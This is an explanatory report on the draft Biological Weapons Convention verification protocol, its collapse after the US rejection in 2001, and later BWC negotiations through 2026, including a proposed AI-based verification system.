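The protocol would have capped inspectors' visits at 120 a year worldwide. Between half and three-quarters of these would have been "transparency visits" to declared facilities chosen at random. Countries that declared more facilities would have been more likely to receive transparency visits, but no country would have received more than seven a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Every country that declared any facilities would have received at least two in five years. A country with 70 eligible facilities could therefore have expected inspectors to visit each one about once a decade at most. Many large plants making drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt at least until the protocol's first review.

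The host would have had two weeks' notice of a visit by up to four inspectors. The inspectors could bring cameras, but only the host could operate them, and the host would decide how much of the site and its records the inspectors saw. According to Brugger, the visits were officially meant to increase confidence in the declarations, encourage accuracy, and promote openness. A visit could have shown that a declared vaccine plant looked like one. Visits were poorly suited to finding a hidden weapons programme, and the draft included other procedures for that.

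If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, another state or the organisation's director-general could have asked about it. The procedure had several steps:

1. The state under question replied in writing, normally within 20 days.
2. If doubts remained, the two sides met.
3. If the meeting did not settle the matter, the director-general could suggest that the state offer a visit to the facility.
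4. If it made no offer within 21 days, the council could vote to impose a visit, on seven days' notice.

States could have used consultations to ask about sites that a country had not declared but arguably should have. Governments could also have invited inspectors to help them prepare declarations or to give technical advice, and the draft reserved 6 to 30 visits a year for this.

### Who could start an investigation

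Any member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, with supporting information such as the approximate time and place of the suspected activity. A field investigation would have examined an area where someone had apparently used or released a biological agent, and a facility investigation would have examined a particular site.

Delegations had disagreed for years over whether a requested investigation should go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, or only if the council approved it. Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* describes how the chairman compromised by giving each kind of request its own rule. The last column below shows what the rules would have meant if all 51 council members had voted.

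| Request | Rule | Votes needed out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
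| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs a simple majority in favour | 26 to approve |
| Suspect facility | Needs a simple majority in favour | 26 to approve |

The protocol would have made it easiest for a government to bring investigators into its own country and hardest to send them into another country's laboratory. The largest change from Article VI was that no government could have stopped an investigation alone. The Soviet Union, for example, would have needed a council majority to block an inquiry into alleged use on its territory, and to block one at the Sverdlovsk plant it would have had to keep its accuser from winning a majority.

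Under the draft protocol, a facility team of up to 25 people could arrive 12 hours after the host was notified of an investigation. The host had to let the team in within 108 hours of that notice, and the team could stay for 84 hours. A modern plant can clean its equipment in a few hours, so the inspectors might have found little physical evidence. The host could also refuse to let them take samples. Field teams could have up to 30 members and stay for 30 days. In both cases, the host could cover sensitive equipment and had the final say on access, though it was expected to find other ways to show that it was complying.

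### The new organisation

An Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, in Geneva or The Hague, would have run the system with about 250 staff. Its counterpart for chemical weapons had 507 fixed-term posts in 2001. All members would have met in a conference, normally once a year. A 51-seat council would have had a fixed number of seats for each region: 12 for Western states, 11 for Africa, 9 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 each for Eastern Europe and for East Asia and the Pacific, and 5 for West and South Asia. A technical secretariat would have collected declarations and sent out inspectors. If a state broke the rules, the conference could have suspended some of its rights or recommended collective action against it, and serious cases could have gone to the UN.

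The protocol would also have set up a second committee, with 57 members, to oversee cooperation with developing countries in areas such as disease control and genetic engineering. Exporting countries would have kept control of their own export rules, but they would have had to review and report on them and publish yearly figures for certain equipment, such as specialised fermenters.

The protocol would have taken effect 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, with a minimum number from each region, and no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Pearson and colleagues approved of this formula because no single state could hold up the protocol by declining to ratify. The drafters had kept individual vetoes out of both its entry into force and its investigations, but they still had to adopt the text by consensus.

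### The July session

Delegations needed consensus even to choose which draft to discuss. When they met in April 2001, Tóth acknowledged that his text could not replace the rolling text unless all of them agreed. Several, including China, refused, for reasons that bear on whether the protocol could have succeeded at all. The United States said almost nothing while the George W. Bush administration, which had taken office in January, reviewed its policy. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* quotes an official in Geneva who thought this silence made other governments reluctant to commit. The session still ended with applause in May, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001).

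The group's 24th session opened on Monday 23 July. Graham Pearson's *Report from Geneva* (2001), in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, gives the fullest account of it. Over the first two days, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported completing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text, most of them through joint statements. Belgium spoke for 28 European countries and Brazil for 36 states from several regions, with some overlap. Supporting the text as the basis for final decisions did not commit states to accepting it, and some speakers kept their reservations. India, which spoke on the third morning, said that the draft needed limited adjustments but no large-scale revision.

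The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, then read out a ten-page statement. He said the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes", because it would do little to stop violators and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk. Press reports had led delegations to expect criticism but not a rejection of the whole approach, and Pearson thinks few had instructions for that case.

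The United States never had to block the protocol formally, because nobody had put it forward for adoption. Its announcement was enough to end the talks. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that most countries were unwilling to continue. Some suggested finishing without the Americans, but Tóth saw no sense in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. On 3 August he told the group that an overwhelming majority of the delegations he had consulted still supported his text, but that they could not continue in the circumstances.

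The group spent the remaining two weeks trying to write a report of what had happened, which also required consensus. Delegations agreed that the group had not fulfilled its mandate and that the mandate remained in force, but not on how to describe the American statement. The United States said it would block any report that named it or referred to "one delegation" or "a delegation". Someone proposed attaching every government's statement as an annex, but the Western group of states refused to set such a precedent. In the early hours of 18 August, the group gave up trying to agree on even a single paragraph. As a result, according to the Bulletin, no official record shows which states took part in the session.

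### The suspended conference

The Fifth Review Conference opened on 19 November 2001, the same autumn that letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. John Bolton, who led the American delegation, called the protocol "dead" and accused six countries of violating the ban. He proposed nine voluntary measures instead, most of which governments could carry out through their own laws. They included criminal penalties for possessing biological weapons, tighter control of dangerous pathogens, and a code of ethics for scientists. Several delegations welcomed the measures but still wanted something legally binding.

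On the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed that the conference end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the mandate's survival was the one thing many delegations would not give up, so the conference could not agree on a final declaration. The protocol's supporters could now use the same veto that had let the United States stop the protocol in July, this time to keep the forum for negotiating it open. The conference's rules allowed a vote, but only after a 48-hour delay, and the proposal came too late for that. Tóth, who was also president of the conference, kept it from failing outright by suspending it for a year, which the delegations accepted by consensus.

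In September 2002, Tucker reports, American officials told allies they would prefer a very short meeting or none until 2006. They threatened to publicly name suspected violators if the meeting discussed verification.

Ninety-four states reconvened on 11 November 2002 for a planned two-week session and reached a decision on the fourth day. Under the BWC Fifth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002), members would meet for one week in each of the next three years, after a two-week meeting of experts, to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on five topics: national laws against biological weapons, the security of pathogens, responses to alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks, disease surveillance, and codes of conduct for scientists. All five resembled items on the American list of the year before. The meetings would reach any conclusions by consensus, and the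 next review conference, due by the end of 2006, would decide whether to do anything further.

The programme did not include declarations, visits or investigations of suspect facilities. The decision also did not mention the Ad Hoc Group, whose 1994 mandate stayed in force with no further session scheduled.

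## Would the protocol have failed without the American rejection?

The United States ended the protocol talks in July 2001, but it was not the only government with serious objections to the chairman's text. If the Americans had accepted the text or kept negotiating over it, the other objectors would have had to choose between letting it through and blocking it themselves. Participants in the talks disagree about what those governments would have done.

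### The American objections

Ambassador Donald Mahley set out the American case in a speech that the State Department released as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities in the United States alone could be relevant to the treaty, and that they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Chemical weapons are easier to monitor because their ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants. States could declare them all, and an undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself. Under the biological protocol, states would declare an almost arbitrary selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also be in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

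Pearson and colleagues, who answered the speech point by point, said the negotiators had meant to list only the most relevant facilities, not every one that might matter. National surveys had put the number of such facilities at 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. If states declared 2,500 facilities worldwide, inspectors would make random visits to about 3.6% of them a year. For comparison, the chemical weapons inspectorate planned to inspect 8% of one class of commercial plant in 2000 and 0.1% of the largest class.

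The selection of facilities was narrow partly because the United States had wanted it that way. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that American negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and, in 2001, opposed declarations by any production plants except vaccine plants. American officials then complained that the text missed relevant facilities.

These replies answer the charge of arbitrariness better than the doubt about detection, since a government could keep a secret programme away from the sites it declared. Rosenberg, who supported the protocol, cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director at the CIA, who thought a commercial plant would be the ideal cover for weapons work. On this argument, a government that had to declare the plant would not risk weapons work there, because inspectors might visit. It would have to build a hidden site instead, with the extra trouble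 and risk of discovery. This account of deterrence is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

John Bolton argued in November 2001 that violators could join the protocol and use it as a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that violators would probably stay out, because joining would make exposure more likely. But if violators stayed out, the protocol would mostly have reassured honest states about one another.

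Mahley also said that the protocol would not help to verify compliance. His critics found this exasperating. He had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the treaty verifiable by the American standard, and that it wanted more openness about facilities that could serve peaceful or military purposes. Tucker adds in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* that American negotiators had insisted on keeping the word "verification" out of the talks.

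The other main objection was that the protocol would reveal secrets. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and that declarations full enough to cover it would expose sensitive work. Companies could suffer too, because even a plant's capacity and layout can be useful to a competitor. If a company covered its equipment during a visit, outsiders might suspect it of hiding a weapon.

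The critics had the stronger argument on trade secrets. The protocol allowed at most seven random visits a year to any country, while the US Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections. By Rosenberg's count, other countries reported twelve trial visits during the talks, and concluded each time that hosts could protect confidential information. Mahley had said in the same 2000 testimony that the United States had not lost its secrets through chemical weapons inspections, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology.

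The American concern about biodefence is harder to judge from outside. Pearson and colleagues could not see what the United States feared, since it already published more about its biodefence programme than any other country. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, suggest that the United States did not want to open several secret biodefence projects, some possibly illegal under the BWC, to international scrutiny.

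### What the mock inspections found

Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories who was an American delegate from 1991 to 1999, gave the technical doubts more substance than Mahley did. In *An Impractical Protocol*, he describes mock inspections that the United States ran from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. The inspectors did not know the sites or their staff. Only investigations of a specific allegation of biological weapons use could establish or rule out a violation. After the more general visits, the inspectors were less confident than before that a legal site was complying.

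Zelicoff gives three reasons. A vaccine plant has nearly everything a weapons plant has, except the equipment for filling munitions. Laboratories seldom keep central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contain mistakes that look like lies. Sites also differ widely in how they store and handle microbes, so inspectors have no clear idea of what is normal.

He also points to Iraq, where UN inspectors could go anywhere without notice and demand any document, but still failed to uncover the full extent of the biological programme. Inspectors under the protocol would have had far weaker powers. Rosenberg argues instead that the inspectors in Iraq were good at noticing when a site did not fit its stated purpose, and that they at least knew what to ask, although proof was harder to get.

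The American results are hard to reconcile with those of the foreign trials, which according to Rosenberg all found that visits would increase confidence. The American trials may have been more rigorous, but they were less open. Zelicoff says a National Security Council staff member held back the results until late in the negotiations, and that the United States then shared them with its Western partners. Rosenberg notes that the United States gave the negotiators no official report on any trial. Zelicoff himself calls the American trials far from exhaustive. As far as these accounts show, all the facilities in both sets of trials were lawful, so the trials could test whether a visit reassures inspectors but not whether it would catch a violator.

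The independent analysts Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, found it "an uncomfortably close question" whether the chairman's text would do more good than harm. They worried most about the exempted sites. For example, a country with fewer than ten biodefence facilities that met the criteria would have had to declare only the largest 80% of them. Other governments would wonder about the rest, and their suspicion could cancel out the reassurance the declarations gave. The three narrowly favoured the text, provided that members strengthened the rules fairly soon.

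Zelicoff's evidence is a good reason to want a different protocol, with fewer routine visits and more investigations of specific suspicions, but a weaker reason to stop negotiating. He expected the Bush administration to reject Tóth's text and then seek a more limited protocol based on investigations alone. Mahley instead told delegates that no redrafting of the text would make it acceptable.

### Two accounts of the failure

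Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the talks were already failing when Mahley spoke. He traces the trouble to the 1994 mandate, which could win consensus only by including everyone's aims. Russia obtained a clause on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, obtained one on trade and scientific cooperation. Each could then block the protocol until it was satisfied, and Tóth's text gave neither much of what it wanted.

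Several other governments were hostile to the draft protocol in the spring of 2001. Russia and China wanted to delete the provision for investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease. Iran said there would be no protocol until delegations settled the question of export controls. Pakistan would support the protocol only if it included a right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan listed "wide differences" on half a dozen subjects and asked to go back to the rolling text. Ward concludes that Western governments would have had to choose between a harmful protocol and none.

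Ward had left the delegation before Tóth released his text. He says the views are his own, but he was defending a government that had taken most of the blame. However, he quotes many of these demands from papers the delegations submitted, so his word is not the only evidence for them.

Jez Littlewood watched the same talks from the secretariat in Geneva, where he worked from 1998 to 2002, first as an intern and then on contract. Tucker's article reviews his book on the negotiations. Littlewood calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure. But he also reports that in July 2001, 28 states asked for 87 changes to the text, some contradictory, and threatened to withhold consensus if they did not get them. The protocol, he writes, "was not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval". Tucker describes him as deeply committed to disarmament and angry about the wasted effort, which makes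 his admission more persuasive because it weakens the case against Washington.

Tucker and Littlewood agree that several governments did not want intrusive inspections, but Tucker gives the American decision more weight. If the Bush administration had backed the protocol, he says, its opponents "would have been unable to block its adoption outright". Under the consensus rules, any one of them could have blocked it by objecting, so Tucker presumably means that none would have risked the political consequences. He notes that when the Clinton administration came to support a binding agreement in the early 1990s, China, India, Iran and Russia found themselves isolated, and the talks began.

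That precedent also supports Ward, since Russia and the non-aligned states demanded concessions in return for their consent in 1994. Ward says that China and some non-aligned states also won concessions at the end of the chemical weapons and nuclear testing talks, but the chairman's text still made up most of the final treaty in each case. He expected a similar final stage in the biological weapons talks to fail because the dissatisfaction was much broader and stronger.

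What governments did in 2001 does not show whether the protocol would have failed anyway. By July, according to Zanders and colleagues, some non-aligned states that had earlier resisted Tóth's text were endorsing it as the basis for final talks. Iran claimed that a consensus had been forming to discuss the text thoroughly and make that session the last. But *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports a suspicion that a few states endorsed the text only to score points, because they expected the Americans to reject it. The complaints made that spring are suspect for a similar reason. Rosenberg thought that American silence had given China, Iran, Pakistan, Libya and Cuba a shield for their own objections. None of these governments had yet had to give an answer that would decide the result.

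The best evidence would be the instructions that delegates took to Geneva in July. Ward would be right about Russia if Moscow had ordered its delegation to object to any text that kept outbreak investigations, and Tucker would be right if it had told the delegation to protest and then stay silent. Tóth's notes of his private consultations might show which demands each government was prepared to drop. It would also help to know who proposed each of the 87 changes, and which were conditions rather than requests.

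Without such papers, the most likely result of American support is a delay. Delegations had four weeks to deal with the 87 changes, and Tucker himself leaves open whether they could have finished in August. They would probably have continued into the autumn, with Russia and China pressing for weaker investigations and the non-aligned states for more aid. A weaker protocol in 2002 seems at least as likely as a final collapse, but this is a guess, because the governments never had to reveal their final positions.

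It is also unclear whether another American administration would have accepted the text. Whitehair and Brugger report that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, thought the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Even if negotiators in Geneva had adopted the protocol, the United States, its most important prospective member, could not have joined without the Senate's approval. Zelicoff expected the protocol to fail there, and Mahley said he could not predict with reasonable confidence that the United States would ever become a party.

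American indecision had also done damage long before July. Ward says divisions inside the US government left the Western states without a leader, and Zelicoff blames weak leadership and little high-level attention under Clinton. Rosenberg adds that Tóth had put so many American demands into his text that he was in a weak position to refuse demands from others.

### Why other governments resisted

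Governments rarely admit that they are obstructing a treaty, so most claims about their motives are inferred from what they asked for. Many of these claims come from American officials.

Ward thinks Russia wanted to hide a weapons programme, and its requests suggest the same. In 1995 it proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms in the BWC, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed threshold quantities of pathogens, below which a facility would count as compliant. Zelicoff points out that such limits mean little for organisms that can multiply without end. At first Russia wanted the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be the only body that could authorise investigations. Later it proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, although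 defectors had exposed the Soviet programme. Its delegates also repeated the old story that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, years after President Yeltsin had admitted offensive work there.

American government reports also raised suspicions about China and Iran. Both wanted to restrict investigations, but Ward calls their motives obscure.

A government may also have lawful secrets to protect. In February 2001 the United States itself proposed letting a host refuse to hand over a sample during a field investigation and allowing investigators to look only at the outside of buildings. Five months later Mahley criticised others for trying to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. A government may ask to limit inspectors' access because it is hiding a weapon or a defence against one, so its demands alone are a poor guide to its motive.

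Another group of governments wanted to end export controls. Their main target was the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mostly Western countries coordinate restrictions on goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a proposal under which an exporter would have had to license a sale if the buyer's government promised peaceful use. If the exporter refused, a panel of independent experts could have overruled it by majority vote. Members would also have had to abolish arrangements such as the Australia Group. Ward objects that an exporter could have defended a refusal only by revealing its intelligence sources.

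He suspects that Iran wanted equipment for weapons and that all four countries also hoped to weaken controls on nuclear technology. The non-aligned states gave a simpler reason, that the controls were discriminatory and broke the promise of scientific exchange in Article X of the BWC. Tóth's text left each state in charge of its own exports, and Pearson and colleagues complain that Mahley was attacking other delegations' speeches rather than the draft. But those speeches mattered if Iran meant what it said about blocking the protocol.

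For many developing countries, aid was the main attraction. Some wanted richer members to be legally required to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 the non-aligned states proposed that requests for technical help should take priority over random visits, which might have left no random visits in a busy year. Zelicoff says the cooperation clauses took up as much negotiating time as the measures against proliferation. Ward saw this interest in aid as indifference to biological weapons, while Pearson and colleagues considered it an ordinary reason to join. Western governments eventually agreed in principle to a committee on cooperation, then argued about how it should make decisions. The United States wanted consensus, and the non-aligned states wanted majority voting, which would have given them control.

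Finally, Littlewood believes that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia supported the protocol only in words, slowed the talks where they could, and privately welcomed the American decision while condemning it in public. This is hard to prove, but if he is right, another government would have openly blocked an agreement even if the United States had been persuaded.

Some of these motives left more room for a deal than others. Money and technical help could have satisfied many of the governments that wanted aid, and stricter rules on access might have reassured those with lawful secrets. But Western governments would not have given up export controls. Only a concession that made the protocol useless for finding illegal programmes could have won over a government that had one. The prospects for a deal therefore depended heavily on what Russia was hiding, and on whether it would have risked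 being the only government to block the protocol to keep that hidden.

### Going on without the United States

Pearson and colleagues proposed a way for willing delegations to go on without the Americans. The states that had supported Tóth's text in July would sponsor a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text by vote. The chemical weapons treaty had taken four years to collect 65 ratifications, the number the protocol also needed, so there would be time to change minds in Washington. If delegations shelved the text instead, they would want to renegotiate its compromises when they returned to it.

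The supporters did not take this route. Many governments seem to have shared Tóth's view that it made no sense to continue without the American biotechnology industry. Rissanen found the other delegations unwilling to finish the text without the United States. Even Iran, one of the harshest critics of the American decision, said an effective protocol needed every country with advanced biotechnology. The European Union wanted an agreement "involving all concerned states".

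American pressure may have contributed. The Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Ireland spoke in favour of a special conference of BWC members. The United States opposed the idea and, according to Rissanen's *Uncertain Future as AHG Drafts Report* (2001), reportedly sent formal protests to Western governments and demanded unity.

Other countries also had practical reasons to hesitate about going ahead without the United States. The new organisation would have lost probably its largest contributor, since earlier drafts had capped any one country's share of the costs at 25%. European companies would have had to accept visits that their American competitors avoided. Russia and China could have cited the American absence as a reason to stay out themselves, leaving a protocol mainly among countries that did not suspect one another. This would still have had some value as a common standard, but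 much less than its supporters had worked for.

A majority vote would probably not have saved the protocol. The supporters of Tóth's text could have outvoted the United States, but they could not have made it join. Majority voting might have changed the earlier bargaining, because no single country could have threatened to stop the project. But America's allies had accepted weaker rules largely because they wanted the United States to join, and they would have wanted that under any voting rule.

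The consensus rule would have mattered more if the only objector had been a country the others could do without. If Cuba alone had rejected the text, it would have had the same formal power as the United States to stop the talks. But Tóth's reason for giving up would not have applied, and the other states would have had good cause to take the protocol to the General Assembly.

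## What has the Biological Weapons Convention agreed since 2001?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gained no binding obligations between 2001 and December 2026. Its members agreed on yearly meetings, a small secretariat and revised reporting forms. They also spent four years negotiating a package of new measures that most of them wanted, but none of it had taken effect by then.

### Meetings that could not decide

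The programme of yearly meetings that began in 2003 left any further action to the next review conference. Later conferences set up similar programmes with new topics. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), every programme covered cooperation on peaceful uses of biology in some form, but nobody thoroughly re-examined the technical side of verification after the expert study of 1993.

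Members still disagree about whether an annual meeting can decide anything of substance. Some insist that only a review conference can, while others think a review conference may delegate its powers to an annual meeting. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a precedent for delegation. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work, so it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. The same states attend both kinds of meeting, and one speaker in 2025 wondered why they could be trusted to decide wisely only at review conferences, which are held every five years.

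The treaty's voluntary measures have grown. In 2011 members revised the forms for their confidence-building reports and created a database to match requests for help with offers, though several delegations consider the database underused. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the treaty's 189 parties had sent confidence-building reports for the year, the sixth annual record in a row.

### The working group of 2022

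The review conference of 2022 put verification back on the agenda. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock. It set up a working group with 15 days of substantive talks a year for four years, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. UNODA lists its seven subjects:

- cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology, under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments;
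- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation of the treaty;
- preparedness and help for countries exposed to biological weapons, under Article VII;
- organisation, institutions and finance.

The group was to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". Because of the word "possible", governments that wanted a binding agreement and governments that did not could accept the same sentence. The 1994 mandate for the protocol talks had used the word in a similar way, in the phrase "possible verification measures". In 2022 and again in 2026, some delegations objected that a verification system had to be binding to be effective. The group could only make recommendations, and its proposals would need approval from a review conference or from a special conference called earlier.

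The 2022 conference went further, deciding to develop one mechanism for reviewing science and another for international cooperation. It asked the working group to recommend how to set them up.

### Two mechanisms

The BWC requires its members to take account of new science when they review the treaty, but in practice they do so briefly, every five years. Under the proposed mechanism, a Review Group open to all parties would follow developments, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 independent experts would do the more detailed work. Temporary groups could each study a single subject. In August 2026 negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report every year and compile its findings for each review conference.

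The cooperation mechanism would help countries with projects such as training and building up laboratories. A Steering Group of up to 20 governments would manage it, and an Advisory Group of all parties would follow its work. India recalled in 2026 that delegates had first discussed funding projects from members' compulsory contributions, then moved to voluntary ones, seeking consensus. Potential donors also wanted recipients to pay part of the cost, which many delegations saw as a barrier for poorer countries.

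Neither mechanism would involve inspections. They deal with different subjects, but CBW Events reports that members were unlikely to adopt one without the other. Governments worried about new weapons valued the scientific review most, and those interested in development valued the aid. This is the kind of issue linkage described earlier, with the usual drawback that a dispute over either mechanism delayed both.

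### Russia's objection in December 2024

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the working group, proposed on 8 December 2024 that a special conference adopt both mechanisms in 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. Delegates were still adjusting the text on the evening of 12 December when Russia stopped the talks. According to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), Russia's objection was about whether one paragraph of the 2022 decisions also applied to the paragraphs on the mechanisms. Meyer understood the objection to mean that the group would have to finish every item on its agenda before members could set up either mechanism.

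Bencini, who had presided when members agreed on the disputed text, rejected this reading. Nearly 40 people spoke the next morning, and many expressed regret. Meyer said that mechanisms delayed in this way would "at best – be born old", according to CBW Events. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

This episode is stronger evidence against the consensus rule than the 2001 collapse. Many governments thought a verification protocol without the United States was hardly worth having. But a scientific panel and a voluntary aid fund could have worked without Russia, so the other members lost something useful because one state objected. However, Russia may not have been the only reluctant state. Iran also said in 2025 that the group should treat all parts of its mandate equally, and it had weakened the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences by using its power to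 block consensus.

### A further group on verification

In July 2025 Meyer circulated a draft covering all seven subjects. Its longest section proposed another working group, open to all parties, on compliance and verification. The group would meet for 20 days a year, at an estimated cost of $600,000, or about 30% of the BWC's annual budget. It would study the political, technical, legal and financial aspects of possible measures, including binding ones.

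The group is studying measures, and any negotiations would come later. CBW Events expected the group's results to go to the review conference after next, due in 2032, which might then open negotiations. On that timetable, talks on a successor to the protocol would begin more than thirty years after the first talks collapsed.

Delegates agreed on the first steps of a verification system, in which governments would submit declarations and an international body would assess them. They disagreed about what should come next. A few wanted to build on the 2001 draft, and others wanted to start over. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group look only at verifying Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Some delegations also wanted verification to cover the promise of cooperation in Article X.

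They also argued about how the new group would make decisions. Some governments wanted it to work solely by consensus, and others complained that consensus had become a veto. The few that insisted most strongly on consensus included states that had recently used it to block decisions. Because the working group itself decided by consensus in practice, those states could also block any proposal to give the new group a different rule. Scharpf described the same trap in the European Community.

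### From half a draft to nearly all of one

The working group met from 8 to 12 December 2025 to agree on a 29-page report. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer refused amendments that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council," he told the group. His method saved time, but any state could still object to the report as a whole.

Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, could not tell whether its delegates wanted a careful text or were trying to use up the time. Iran repeatedly proposed changes that had found no support in earlier sessions. By Friday evening, delegates had reached page 21 and agreed on about half the text.

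The annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday and closed the same day. For the third year running, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part. Consultations planned for 20 minutes lasted 90, and the meeting adopted neither its rules of procedure nor its programme of work. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) had set aside three days for a general debate, the budget, the secretariat's annual report and efforts to get the remaining countries to join. About a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute, and none explicitly supported Russia.

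BWC rules normally let a simple majority settle questions of procedure, but here members were still trying to adopt the rules. One suggestion in the working group was to make the rules for review conferences permanent, so that each conference would not have to adopt them again. Guthrie (2025) thought that a finished working group report would have put considerable pressure on members to hold a full annual meeting, because they would have needed one to take the work forward.

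In February 2026 the agreed share of the text rose from about 60% to 75%. Meyer warned that most of what remained required political choices. By the end of the August session, according to the secretariat, delegates had formally or informally accepted 93.5% of the text.

That figure makes the result look more secure than it was. Delegates accept each paragraph provisionally and can withdraw if they do not accept the whole text. In August, some refused in the formal meeting to confirm wording they had approved in private consultations. The remaining text also included the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies one as controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, which were also disputed in the protocol talks. Meyer had set aside two others, the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting.

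Russia and Iran were obstacles to agreement, and their ministers had agreed a week before the session to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. By then the United States was an obstacle too. It opposed letting the aid fund take money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union. It alone held out against compromise wording on fair geographical representation among the scientific experts.

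When the final session opened on 7 December 2026, delegates had five days to finish and had not agreed on the report. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them in a video address to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

Even a complete report would leave the decisions to the 2027 review conference. Governments could reopen the text there, and they would have to accept a budget two to three times the current one and appoint people to the new bodies. Meyer wanted the conference to be able to put some of the measures into effect immediately, because a decision that only started another process might produce nothing until 2032. Bencini warned in August that the whole effort risked "imploding" if the working group failed. CBW Events doubted that many states would then pay for another four years of talks.

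### Verification by AI

In 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for biological weapons. American officials held an event on the proposal in Geneva on 15 December, during the annual meeting. The attendance of Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that the US government took the idea seriously. However, CBW Events reported that many aspects were still unresolved.

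Guthrie had warned a week earlier that classified information might leak if governments used it to train a shared system, and that states might not trust a finding of non-compliance if nobody could see how the system had reached it.

Without compulsory declarations or inspections, such a system would also have to rely on voluntary reports, intelligence and public data, and some delegations had already expressed concern about using open sources. AI might detect that a vaccine plant was buying far more equipment than its output required, but somebody would still have to visit it to find out why. The American proposal would therefore be most useful alongside compulsory declarations and visits. It is unclear whether the United States would accept those, since its delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text in August 2026.

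### Why nobody called a vote

BWC members could have bypassed Russia's objection in December 2024 by calling a special conference. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that one would meet if a majority of parties asked for it, and France had prepared a declaration for parties to sign. The conference could have adopted the two mechanisms by a two-thirds vote under the usual rules. But no conference met, and by August 2025 it was nearly too late for one to save much time.

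The usual fear of being outvoted on a later question also applied to a special conference, but the timing problem that Revill and colleagues described was less serious. The conference would have met to consider one prepared text after months of consultation, so its president could have called a vote before the last day.

Support may have been a bigger problem. Thirty-nine states sponsored a paper defending the plan for a special conference. Most were European, and none was from Africa or Latin America. The treaty had 187 parties at the time, so 94 would have had to request the conference. Many more than 39 wanted the mechanisms, and some would probably have signed a request if France had pressed them. But a state could favour the mechanisms without being willing to force them past Russia, and no one found out how many were willing.

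Members also set the BWC's budget by consensus, so any one of them could still have blocked funding for a new body that a majority had created. Voluntary contributions would have solved this problem more easily for the aid mechanism than for the scientific one, whose supporters wanted secure funding to keep the experts independent.

CBW Events asked whether voting might be a lesser evil than taking the work to another forum. It probably was for the two mechanisms, because they could have done useful work without Russia's cooperation. Voting would help much less with verification, because a majority could set up a group to study the subject but could not bind an unwilling government.

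### What the unverified ban is worth

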